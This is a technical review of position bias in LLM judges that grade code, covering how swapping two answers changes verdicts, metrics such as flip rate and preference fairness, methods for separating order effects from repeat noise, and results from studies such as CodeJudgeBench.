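# Order effects in LLM-as-judge grading of code: how swapping two answers changes the verdict, and what this does to benchmarks and routing labels

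## What is an LLM judge, and when is its grade a noisy label?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade the output of other models. Benchmark builders use them to score answers, coding agents use them to choose between candidate patches, and the grades often become training data for other systems. When the output is code, the judge usually reads the task and one or two attempted solutions and gives a verdict without running anything. Researchers have known since 2023 that if a judge reads the same two solutions in the opposite order, it sometimes picks a different winner. The code is the same both times, so the grade must partly reflect the order of presentation. This is a problem wherever someone treats the grade as a fact about the code, whether in a leaderboard or in the labels that train a router (a system that decides which of several models should answer a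 query).

### Why models grade code at all

When a project has a thorough set of tests, running them is normally a better way to check code than asking an LLM judge. But many tasks have no tests, or have tests that cover only part of the behaviour, so a tiny edit can break a program without failing any test. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges as a substitute for complete tests and exhaustive human review where neither is available. It also points to coding agents, in which a judge may rank candidate patches before the system compiles and runs any of them. Judges can be useful even when tests exist, because running thousands of solutions means maintaining a working environment for each. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to study judging without execution.

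Some qualities of code can't be checked by running it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by the coding company Cognition. The task was to route every warning in a C++ project through one new helper function. For warnings of several lines, the model Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest straight to the error stream. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the helper, but a maintainer would object because if someone later changed where the helper writes, the first line of a warning would be separated from the rest. Tests of behaviour pass both versions, so the benchmark uses tests to check correctness and a language model to judge readability and convention.

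Code that passes its tests is often still unacceptable to maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. They complained about style, but also that some patches broke other code or did not fix the problem.

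### Two ways of asking

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years in the Gregorian calendar, and two models return these answers:

```
Answer X
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

Answer Y
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

X is correct. Y omits the rule that a century year divisible by 400 is a leap year, so it is correct for nearly all other years but fails on 2000.

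In pairwise grading the judge sees both answers and names the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. A short prompt might run:

```
Task: write is_leap(year), which returns True for leap years.
Answer A: (code of X)
Answer B: (code of Y)
Compare the answers briefly. End with one letter: A, B, or C for a tie.
```

A typical output would be a sentence explaining that Answer B mishandles the year 2000, followed by the letter A. A script then extracts the letter, looks up which answer was in that slot, and stores "X is better".

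In single-answer grading, also called pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score:

```
Task: write is_leap(year), which returns True for leap years.
Answer: (code of Y)
Assess the answer briefly. End with a rating from 1 to 10.
```

Here the judge might write that the function handles ordinary years but misses some centuries, and then give the number 6. To compare X with Y, the script calls the judge again to score X and picks the answer with the higher score.

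Both prompts follow the pattern in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the practice its name and its standard forms. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes both with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the C's are the candidates and R is the result. Grading is pointwise when n = 1 and pairwise when n = 2. The result may be a score, a ranking or a selection.

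The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 20 models on one question takes 190 pairwise comparisons but only 20 single scores. Single scores may fail to separate two answers of nearly the same quality, but the judge sees only one answer at a time, so there is no answer order to affect the grade. For that reason, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had its judges assess every solution in isolation.

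In either form, a script extracts the label from generated text, and this extraction can fail regardless of whether the judge is biased. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model tuned for code, returned a usable A or B on about 99% of inputs. A general-purpose Qwen configuration did so on about 44%, and often generated rambling text until it reached the length limit.

### One pair, two labels

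Suppose a pairwise judge grades the leap-year pair twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order (an order swap), and returns "A" both times.

| Slot A | Slot B | Verdict | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | A | X is better |
| Y | X | A | Y is better |

X wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second. This is a flip, meaning that the judge picked a different answer after the swap, even though it picked the same slot. The two recorded labels contradict each other, and if one answer is better, exactly one label is wrong. Here the second label is wrong, but we need knowledge of the calendar to tell, because nothing in the judge's output shows which label is wrong.

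The argument assumes that X and Y differ in quality. If they are equally good and the judge can declare a tie, it should do so, and both labels are wrong. If the judge can't declare a tie, none of its possible verdicts is correct.

Most of the difficulty comes from asking the judge only once. A pipeline that shows each pair in a single order records only one row of the table, so it has no evidence of whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. Even when both orders give the same verdict, the label can be wrong, because a judge that overlooks the 400-year rule could prefer the shorter Y both times.

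### Random and systematic error

Label noise means errors in recorded labels. The harm it does depends heavily on whether the errors are biased in some direction.

Suppose model P truly has the better answer on 60 of 100 coding tasks and model Q has the better answer on the other 40. Suppose also that the judge has a 10% chance of getting each verdict wrong, regardless of which answer is better or which is shown first. On average, P loses 6 of its 60 wins and gains 4 of Q's 40, so the judge records 58 wins for P and 42 for Q. This random error shrinks the gap between the models from 20 points to 16 but leaves the better model ahead on average. In any one set of 100 tasks, chance will move the count by a few points either way.

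Now suppose a judge grades 80 of the same tasks correctly but picks whichever answer comes first on the other 20. Assume those 20 are a representative sample, so P should win 12 and Q should win 8. If the script always places P first, P wins 48 of the correctly graded tasks plus all 20 of the others, for a result of 68 to 32. If the script always places P second, P wins only those 48 and Q, the weaker model, wins 52. This is a type of systematic error called position bias, where the judge favours one position regardless of the answer in it. Collecting more tasks does not help, because 10,000 tasks with P always second would still put Q ahead, and the result would look much more precise.

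In a third arrangement, the script randomizes the order of the two answers in every pair. About half of the 20 slot-decided verdicts then go to P, and the record again shows about 58 to 42, the same as under random error of one in ten. The judge is as biased as before, but its bias no longer consistently favors one model. The same defect in a judge can therefore do mild or serious harm, depending on how the answers are ordered within the pairs.

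Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their experiments on code. They repeated identical prompts to measure how often a judge's verdict changes by chance, and separately changed one irrelevant cue at a time to see whether verdicts shift in a consistent direction. Several cues pushed verdicts towards the option they favoured, which raised measured accuracy when that option was correct and lowered it otherwise. If a verdict flips when one pair of answers is swapped, that single result can't show whether the judge favours the first slot or whether its verdict would have changed anyway if the same prompt had been repeated.

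### Gold labels from unit tests

We need a reference answer, called the gold label, to tell whether a verdict is wrong. For code, the gold label usually comes from unit tests, which are small programs that run a solution on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

Jiang and colleagues built their pairs of answers from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. For code generation, they had several models write solutions to each problem and counted a solution as good only if it passed every test. They then paired one good solution with one bad one at random, dropping problems whose solutions were all good or all bad. With similar procedures for code repair and test writing, this gave 5,352 pairs, each with a known right answer, so guessing would score 50%. The best of the 26 judges they tried in mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%, and several judges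 without extended reasoning stayed below 60%. Even leaving order effects aside, a judge of that generation used to label these pairs, which were chosen to be hard, would have mislabelled about one in six at best.

A gold label is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In the leap-year example, a test set with the years 1900, 2023 and 2024 passes both answers and would label Y "good". Y fails once the year 2000 is added. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks from a benchmark of real GitHub issues and found material faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. The review covered only tasks that OpenAI's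 o3 model did not consistently solve, so the share for the whole benchmark is surely lower. A second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken, some because the tests were too strict and some because they were so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Competition problems specify their inputs and outputs exactly, so they are probably less exposed to the naming problem, though not to thin coverage.

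Human verdicts are no more reliable as a standard. METR asked maintainers to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. When two answers pass every test and differ only in style, the tests provide no gold label, so human preference is the only reference. Some apparent judge errors in any study will therefore be errors in the reference. Flips are a partial exception, because two contradictory verdicts on the same pair can be detected without a reference.

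### The 2023 study and the swap-and-tie rule

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models could replace human raters of chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, one of them coding, and compared model verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time, and this result made LLM judges popular. Those figures exclude ties, and the study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on the first-part questions was 66%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 63%.

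To isolate position bias, the experiment used pairs of answers that differed little in quality. GPT-3.5 answered the first part of each question twice, with enough randomness in the sampling to make the two answers similar but not identical. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders, using a prompt that explicitly told them not to let the order influence their decision.

| Judge (2023) | Same result in both orders | Favoured first | Favoured second |
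|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The small remainders are outputs in the wrong format. Claude-v1 changed its verdict on three pairs in four when the answers were swapped, always choosing whichever came first. Part of this was a bias towards the name "Assistant A". When the experimenters renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and its bias shifted towards the second answer. The test was deliberately hard, with answers that even people could not always tell apart. Verdicts were much more consistent when the answers differed in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the far weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

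Verdicts on coding questions stayed the same when the answers were swapped in 86% of cases, level with mathematics and far above writing at 42%. The remaining 14% all favoured the first answer. The breakdown by category does not name the judge, and every percentage in it is an even number, which suggests about 50 comparisons per category and so perhaps seven flips on code. Zheng and colleagues added that the judges were more confident on mathematics and coding, though often wrong. These figures come from models that were replaced long ago, so they are no guide to the present size of the effect. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) still reports strong position bias among judges of code.

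The study also proposed calling the judge twice, with the order swapped, and recording a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. Most later work starts from this rule. As an alternative, the study suggested assigning positions at random and relying on a large number of comparisons, as in the coin toss above. Li and colleagues credit the swap-and-tie rule to this study and note that others have since used it to produce training labels from pairwise verdicts. The rule doubles the number of calls. For the leap-year pair, it replaces two contradictory labels with a single tie. The tie correctly records that the judge's verdicts were inconsistent, but it is the wrong label for the code, because X handles the year 2000 and Y does not.

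## How is order inconsistency measured?

Researchers measure order inconsistency by having the judge grade many pairs of answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict flips. Common ways of summarising this count can hide most of the flips, and some verdicts would have changed even without a swap.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, the judge can't declare a tie, and it always returns the same verdict for the same prompt. Judging a pair in both orders then has four possible outcomes. The last column gives invented shares for a judge tested on 100 pairs.

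| Outcome | Correct answer shown first | Correct answer shown second | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | right | right | R = 70% |
| Wrong twice | wrong | wrong | W = 10% |
| First slot twice | right | wrong | F = 15% |
| Second slot twice | wrong | right | S = 5% |

The usual measures are sums and differences of these shares:

- The flip rate is F + S, here 20%. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, use the same definition.
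- Position consistency is R + W, here 80%. It is always 100% minus the flip rate.
- The direction of bias is F − S, here 10 points towards the first slot.
- Accuracy with the correct answer first, written A, is R + F, here 85%.
- Accuracy with the correct answer second, written B, is R + S, here 75%.

Separating R from W requires a gold label, but counting flips does not. In the 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, R + W corresponds to the share of pairs with the same result in both orders. F and S correspond to the shares where the judge favoured the first and the second answer, respectively.

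If the judge may declare ties, a pair has nine possible outcomes instead of four, and researchers must decide how to count a win in one order and a tie in the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts this as inconsistent. *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on text summaries, puts these mixed results in a separate group. Of the 142 inconsistent pairs for the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge chose the first slot both times in 38 and the second slot both times in 68, and the other 36 were mixed. Excluding the mixed pairs would therefore lower this judge's count by about a quarter. This report counts a flip only when the winner changes, not when a verdict changes to or from a tie, so figures from studies with a broader rule will be somewhat higher.

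### Why two accuracy scores are not enough

A − B equals F − S, so flips towards the first slot cancel flips towards the second. A study with gold labels that reports only A and B, and treats the gap between them as the size of the position bias, can therefore understate the bias.

Simple bounds show how much the gap can hide. The flip rate F + S can't be smaller than |A − B|, and it is that small only if all the flips go the same way. For the upper limit, add the two accuracies, which gives A + B = 2R + F + S. Since R can't be negative, the flip rate can't exceed A + B. Adding the two error rates instead gives 2 − A − B = 2W + F + S, so the flip rate can't exceed 2 − A − B either. Altogether:

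|A − B| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(A + B, 2 − A − B)

A judge that scores 75% in both orders could flip on anywhere from none to half of all pairs. It never flips if it is right in both orders on 75% of pairs and wrong in both on the other 25%. It flips on half if it is right in both orders on 50% of pairs, picks the first slot both times on 25%, and picks the second slot both times on 25%. High accuracy narrows the range, since a judge that scores 95% in both orders can flip on at most 10% of pairs. If a study reports the flip rate f alongside the accuracies A and B, readers can calculate all four shares. For example, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is R = (A + B − f)/2.

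A model can have similar flip rates on two tasks even when its average lean towards one position differs. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, a model compared pairs of statements in both orders. In one replication, it leaned towards the second statement by an average of 3.6 points of probability, and its flip rate was 8.8%. In another, it had almost no lean (0.3 points), and its flip rate was 8.5%.

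Another common measure of direction has the same weakness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and defined position bias as |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts for the first slot over both orders. Without ties, this is half of |F − S|. With ties, it is hard to interpret, because every tie lowers P(A) even if the judge has no bias. This may explain why the small open model Qwen 3 8B has a bias of 0.192 on MT-Bench but a flip rate of 18.9%. Without ties, that bias would require flips on at least 38% of pairs.

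### Repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness

The most widely used definitions come from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. They compared existing answers from two benchmarks with a fixed baseline answer to the same question. The baseline was Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, for the 30 models on MT-Bench, and human work for the 10 models on DevBench. The DevBench tasks they used concern software design, such as class diagrams and architecture plans, so they are close to programming but do not involve judging code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which took 4,800 calls for MT-Bench and 2,240 for DevBench. The version published in December 2025 covers 15 judges, mostly models from 2023 and 2024.

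Repetition stability (RS) measures whether the judge repeats itself when nothing changes. For each prompt, take the most common verdict and divide its count by the number of runs, then average over prompts:

RS = average of (runs with the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times on a sample of questions, at temperature 1, which leaves the judge's output partly random. With three runs and two possible verdicts, at least two runs must agree, so verdicts chosen by coin toss would still score 0.75 on average.

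Position consistency (PC) is the measure defined above, the share of pairs with the same result in both orders.

Preference fairness (PF) measures direction. It runs from −1, where the judge always picks the first slot, through 0 to +1, where it always picks the second. Earlier work either divided the number of first-slot and second-slot flips by all pairs or looked only at their shares among the flips. Shi and colleagues objected that raw counts depend on the size of the dataset, and that looking only at the flips is unfair to a judge with very few of them. Their formula multiplies the two together. If n_F and n_S are the numbers of first-slot and second-slot flips, the raw score is

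n_S × n_S/(n_F + n_S) − n_F × n_F/(n_F + n_S)

which they then rescale to run from −1 to +1. The formula is simpler than it looks. The numerator is n_S² − n_F², which factors into (n_S − n_F)(n_S + n_F), so the raw score is just n_S − n_F. After rescaling, PF = S − F. Where gold labels exist, this is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, B − A.

| Judge | MT-Bench RS | MT-Bench PC | MT-Bench PF | DevBench RS | DevBench PC | DevBench PF |
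|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4's flips on MT-Bench nearly cancel out. It was inconsistent on 18% of pairs, favouring the second slot on about 10% and the first on 8%, so its preference fairness is close to zero. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of pairs on DevBench, nearly all towards the second slot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither slot on MT-Bench but clearly favoured one on DevBench, so a direction measured on one kind of task may not hold on another.

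Shi and colleagues conclude from capable judges' high repetition stability that their position bias is not random variation. That is convincing for GPT-4o, which almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt. It is less clear for o1-mini, as putting repeats and swaps on the same scale shows.

### Separating order from chance

Hosted judges can return different verdicts for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on a Google cloud platform. Two runs with identical prompts gave different verdicts on 0.13% to 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge and benchmark. Ayyagari suspects that the way servers batch and route requests causes this variation, but did not test it. Some of the verdict changes that such a judge makes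 when the answers are swapped are therefore due to chance.

To separate the two effects, let a be the probability that the judge is right about a particular pair when the correct answer comes first, and b the probability when it comes second. Call the judge once in each order. The two calls name different winners if one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

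Now call the judge twice in the same order. With the correct answer first, the two calls disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). With the correct answer second, they disagree with probability 2b(1 − b). The mean of the two is

a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

Subtracting this from the disagreement across orders leaves a² + b² − 2ab, which equals (a − b)². The result is zero if the order makes no difference, however random the judge is.

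For example, take a pair with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first, but does no better than chance when it comes second. Calls in opposite orders disagree with probability 0.50, while repeated calls in the same order disagree with probability 0.34 on average. The difference is 0.16, which equals (a − b)². About two-thirds of this pair's apparent flips are therefore due to the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

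Over a benchmark, the subtraction gives the average of (a − b)² across pairs. Because the gaps are squared, bias towards the first slot on some pairs can't cancel bias towards the second on others. If the judge is deterministic, a and b are each 0 or 1, repeated runs never disagree, and the result is the flip rate.

The same formulas give a test that needs no repeats. If order has no effect, a and b both equal some probability p, and the disagreement across orders is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to four families of open models grading general chat prompts. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, so chance alone can't explain their reversals. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) fall below the limit, where the test can't separate chance from position bias. Allowing ties raises the limit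 to two-thirds. Llama3-8B-Instruct still exceeded it in the tests by Feng and colleagues, with inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs.

For judges below the limit, researchers need repeats, and some published figures can be converted. If three runs split two to one, the majority share is 2/3, and two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. So with two possible verdicts, the disagreement between repeats is twice the shortfall of the majority share from 1. Shi and colleagues report this majority share as repetition stability, and Norman and colleagues report it as self-consistency. Applying the conversion to their MT-Bench figures gives:

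| Judge | Study | Disagreement across orders | Disagreement between repeats (estimated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 24% | 0% | 24 points |
| o1-mini | Shi and colleagues | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | Norman and colleagues | 19% | 1% | 18 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Norman and colleagues | 11% | 7% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Norman and colleagues | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

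GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same position consistency for different reasons. GPT-4o reliably gave different verdicts in the two orders, while most of o1-mini's changes look like random variation between repeated runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, this repeat noise could account for all the flips. These estimates are rough because Shi and colleagues measured repeats on a small sample, ties would lower the repeat figures somewhat, and Norman and colleagues do not explain how they combined several runs into one flip rate. If they used majority verdicts, they had already removed some of the noise, so subtracting repeat noise from the flip rate removes too much.

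A judge that always picks the same slot is perfectly repeatable, so high agreement between repeats is no evidence against position bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts and also the largest flip rate on MT-Bench. Similar repeat rates in the two orders are no evidence against bias either. A judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 picks the first slot almost every time, and its repeats disagree equally often in both orders. In a pilot on 80 prompts, Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5's repeats disagreed 2.86% of the time in one order and 2.89% in the other, and that the same model won overall in both orders. Ayyagari took this as ruling out position bias between the two models being compared, though not between models closer in quality. The unchanged winner is better evidence than the repeat rates, but it only excludes a bias strong enough to reverse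 the overall result. A direct test would compare each pair's verdicts across the two orders.

Some studies combine position effects and sampling noise by design. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs, randomizing the order each time, and found an average "flip rate" of 13.6%. Yagubyan defines flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the majority, while Ayyagari defines it as the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. If ten runs split eight to two, Yagubyan's flip rate is 20% and Ayyagari's is 36% (16 of the 45 pairs of runs). Neither number is comparable with a flip rate from an order swap.

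### How many repeats does this take?

The minimum is two calls in each order, or four per pair of answers. Four calls give very little information about any single pair but can be enough to estimate an average. If every pair had a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, then 400 pairs with four calls each would estimate the order effect of 0.16 to within about 0.04 either way, at 95% confidence. To estimate the average over a benchmark, it is usually better to use extra calls on more pairs than on more repeats.

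Measuring the order effect on one particular pair takes many more calls. With ten calls in each order, the estimated gap between a and b in the example would be 0.4 with a margin of error of about 0.36, which barely excludes zero. With 25 calls in each order, the margin would still be 0.23.

Estimating a and b from the observed shares and squaring the difference gives too large a result on average, because chance differences between the shares add to it. In the example, four calls per order would give about 0.245 on average instead of 0.16. Comparing only separate calls with one another, as in the subtraction above, avoids this error. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses a correction of this kind with four repeats in each order, on two open models of about 30 billion parameters.

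Published advice on the number of runs varies with the aim. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs to check whether a judge is stable, with caching turned off because a stored reply would make repeats look identical. Ayyagari recommends at least five to put an error margin on a leaderboard. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

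For some judges, one call in each order is enough. Shaik and colleagues ran four small open models on their own hardware, always taking the most probable token. Repeating the same order for 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. Earlier work reviewed in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) also found no variation in locally run open models at temperature 0, but found some in GPT-4o. Checking 100 pairs takes little compute, but finding no changes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

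Another way to avoid repeats is to read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible verdict, which give a and b directly from one call per order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used such probabilities to improve accuracy. The method works best if the judge answers immediately. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning and are usually close to 0 or 1. On a second run, the judge might reason differently and give the opposite verdict an equally high probability. Many providers also do not make these probabilities available.

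### The order-determined share

Working out what flips do to a benchmark or to training labels requires a simpler model of the judge. Suppose that on a share q of pairs, the slot alone decides the verdict. On the remaining pairs the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and is right with probability c. This q is the order-determined share. (Awuni and colleagues use the same letter for something else, the probability that a judge picks the first slot.) Averaged over both orders, the judge's accuracy is

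(1 − q) × c + q/2

The second term is q/2 because a verdict that flips is always right in one order and wrong in the other. For the invented judge at the start of this section, q = 0.20 and c = 70/80 = 0.875, so the average accuracy is 80%, halfway between its scores of 85% and 75%.

If the judge's verdicts are fixed, q equals the flip rate. If they vary, q has no single correct value, because order can partly decide a pair. For example, a pair with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 counts as 0.50 of an order-determined pair under the raw flip rate, and as 0.16 after subtracting the repeat noise. The gap between a and b, 0.40, is the smallest share of verdicts that must depend on the slot. For any a and b, this gap is no larger than the raw flip rate and no smaller than the noise-corrected figure, so those two figures are upper and lower limits for q. The limits are nearly equal when repeats rarely disagree.

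The model also leaves out ties and the direction of the bias. A judge that always favours the first slot can have the same q as one that favours each slot equally often, but the two distort results very differently when a script always shows the same model first. The order-determined pairs are not a random sample either, since Shi and colleagues found more flips where the two answers were closer in quality. Because q depends on the judge, the prompt and the set of pairs, a value measured on chat answers may be wrong for code.

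A judge with a low q can still be inaccurate, because q does not measure c. Shaik and colleagues tested four models on a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. The first verdict was right on 47–51% of the pairs that flipped and on only 60–69% of the pairs that did not.

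## How often do judges change their verdict on code?

The best judges of 2025 gave inconsistent verdicts on roughly 12–28% of pairs of code that developers had chosen between when the two answers were swapped. Some smaller judges did so on more than half. For competition problems, where tests show which answer is right, researchers have published only the judges' accuracy in each order, from which we can calculate only a wide range for how often verdicts changed. The newest judges in any published order-swap test date from spring 2026.

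### Which slot do judges favour?

Jiang and colleagues gave every pair in CodeJudgeBench to each judge twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second. The 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge picks the program that solves the problem.
- In code repair (2,409 pairs), the judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and picks the fix that works.
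- In test generation (840 pairs), each answer is one test case, consisting of an input and an expected output. The judge picks the one whose output is right.

Strong models from early and mid-2025 wrote the answers, so the mistakes are often subtle. General-purpose judges were prompted to write their own solution before comparing the answers, and were not allowed to declare a tie.

A judge's accuracy differed by up to 14 points between the two orders, so the judge with the largest gap changed its verdict on at least 14% of pairs in that task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B, an open reasoning model trained for judging, did better on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first on code generation but second on code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, also had the smallest gaps. Small gaps are hard to interpret, though,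 because chance alone can produce a gap of two to four points on sets of this size if about 30% of verdicts flip.

Jiang and colleagues published a revised version in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. It still covers 26 judges and the same three tasks, and adds tests with changed variable names and misleading comments. They report that all the models are sensitive to changes like these and to the order of the answers.

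In an April 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on the same pairs. The runs without an added cue work as a plain order-swap test.

| Judge | Task | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Gap (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Code generation | 67.5% | 75.4% | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code repair | 74.4% | 79.8% | −5.4 |
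| Qwen3-4B | Test generation | 58.4% | 71.1% | −12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code generation | 61.0% | 44.3% | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code repair | 67.4% | 49.3% | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Test generation | 62.4% | 38.0% | +24.4 |

Qwen3-4B leans towards the second slot on every task, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B leans more strongly towards the first. Both models have the same developer and are similar in size, so those facts would not have helped to predict which slot each one favours.

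On test generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts contain almost no information about which answer is correct. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is 50.2%. It scored about 62% when the correct answer came first and about 38% when it came second, which is what a program would score if it ignored the answers and picked the first one 62% of the time.

The scores for Qwen3-4B need more caution, because it seems to have given a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs. The study reports that figure for a general-purpose Qwen configuration, and Qwen3-4B is the only one it includes. Its accuracy is well above 44% on every task, so the scores must leave out the inputs without a verdict. Those inputs seem to be mostly hard ones, because weighting its scores on easy, medium and hard code-generation pairs by the true number of each gives 65.2% and 72.3%, below the published 67.5% and 75.4%. The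 same calculation reproduces the published figure for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which almost always gave a usable verdict. The two columns for Qwen3-4B may therefore cover partly different pairs, which could explain some of the gap between them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an unspecified GPT model, but reported its accuracy only with the correct answer first. The study lists GPT's overall accuracy under eleven cues on three tasks, and all 33 changes from the no-cue score equal those of Qwen3-4B to two decimal places. Two models tested separately would not match like that, so the GPT table probably contains an error, and we can't use its figures as independent evidence.

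### Hard pairs and repeated runs

CodeJudgeBench sorts its pairs into easy, medium and hard according to how many of the strongest judges got them right. Since the flip rate can't exceed twice the average error rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on code generation gives these limits:

| Difficulty | Accuracy over both orders | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.9% | 2% |
| Medium | 90.0% | 20% |
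| Hard | 62.2% | 76% |

Order can therefore have had almost no effect on this judge's verdicts on the easy pairs. This reasoning is partly circular, because the strongest judges' own verdicts decided which pairs count as easy. If those judges changed their verdict on a pair when the answers were swapped, the pair was less likely to be classed as easy. Still, a benchmark made up mostly of easy pairs would make almost any strong judge look consistent.

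Flips alone can't explain the lowest scores on hard pairs. When a judge flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so flips pull its average accuracy towards 50% but can't push it below that. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 36.6% on the hard code-generation pairs, so it must have been wrong in both orders on at least 27% of them, and swapping the order would not reveal those errors.

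The two judges tested by Zhao and colleagues show larger gaps on harder pairs:

| Judge | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Code generation | −0.6 | −7.7 | −12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code repair | −1.7 | −0.7 | −11.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Test generation | −9.7 | −14.0 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code generation | +11.7 | +17.9 | +20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code repair | +14.7 | +15.0 | +23.0 |
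| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Test generation | +19.1 | +25.5 | +26.0 |

Each gap is again in points and equals the score when the correct answer comes first minus the score when it comes second. Qwen3-4B has almost no position bias on easy programs and fixes, and the bias appears only when the choice gets difficult. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has a clear bias even on easy pairs.

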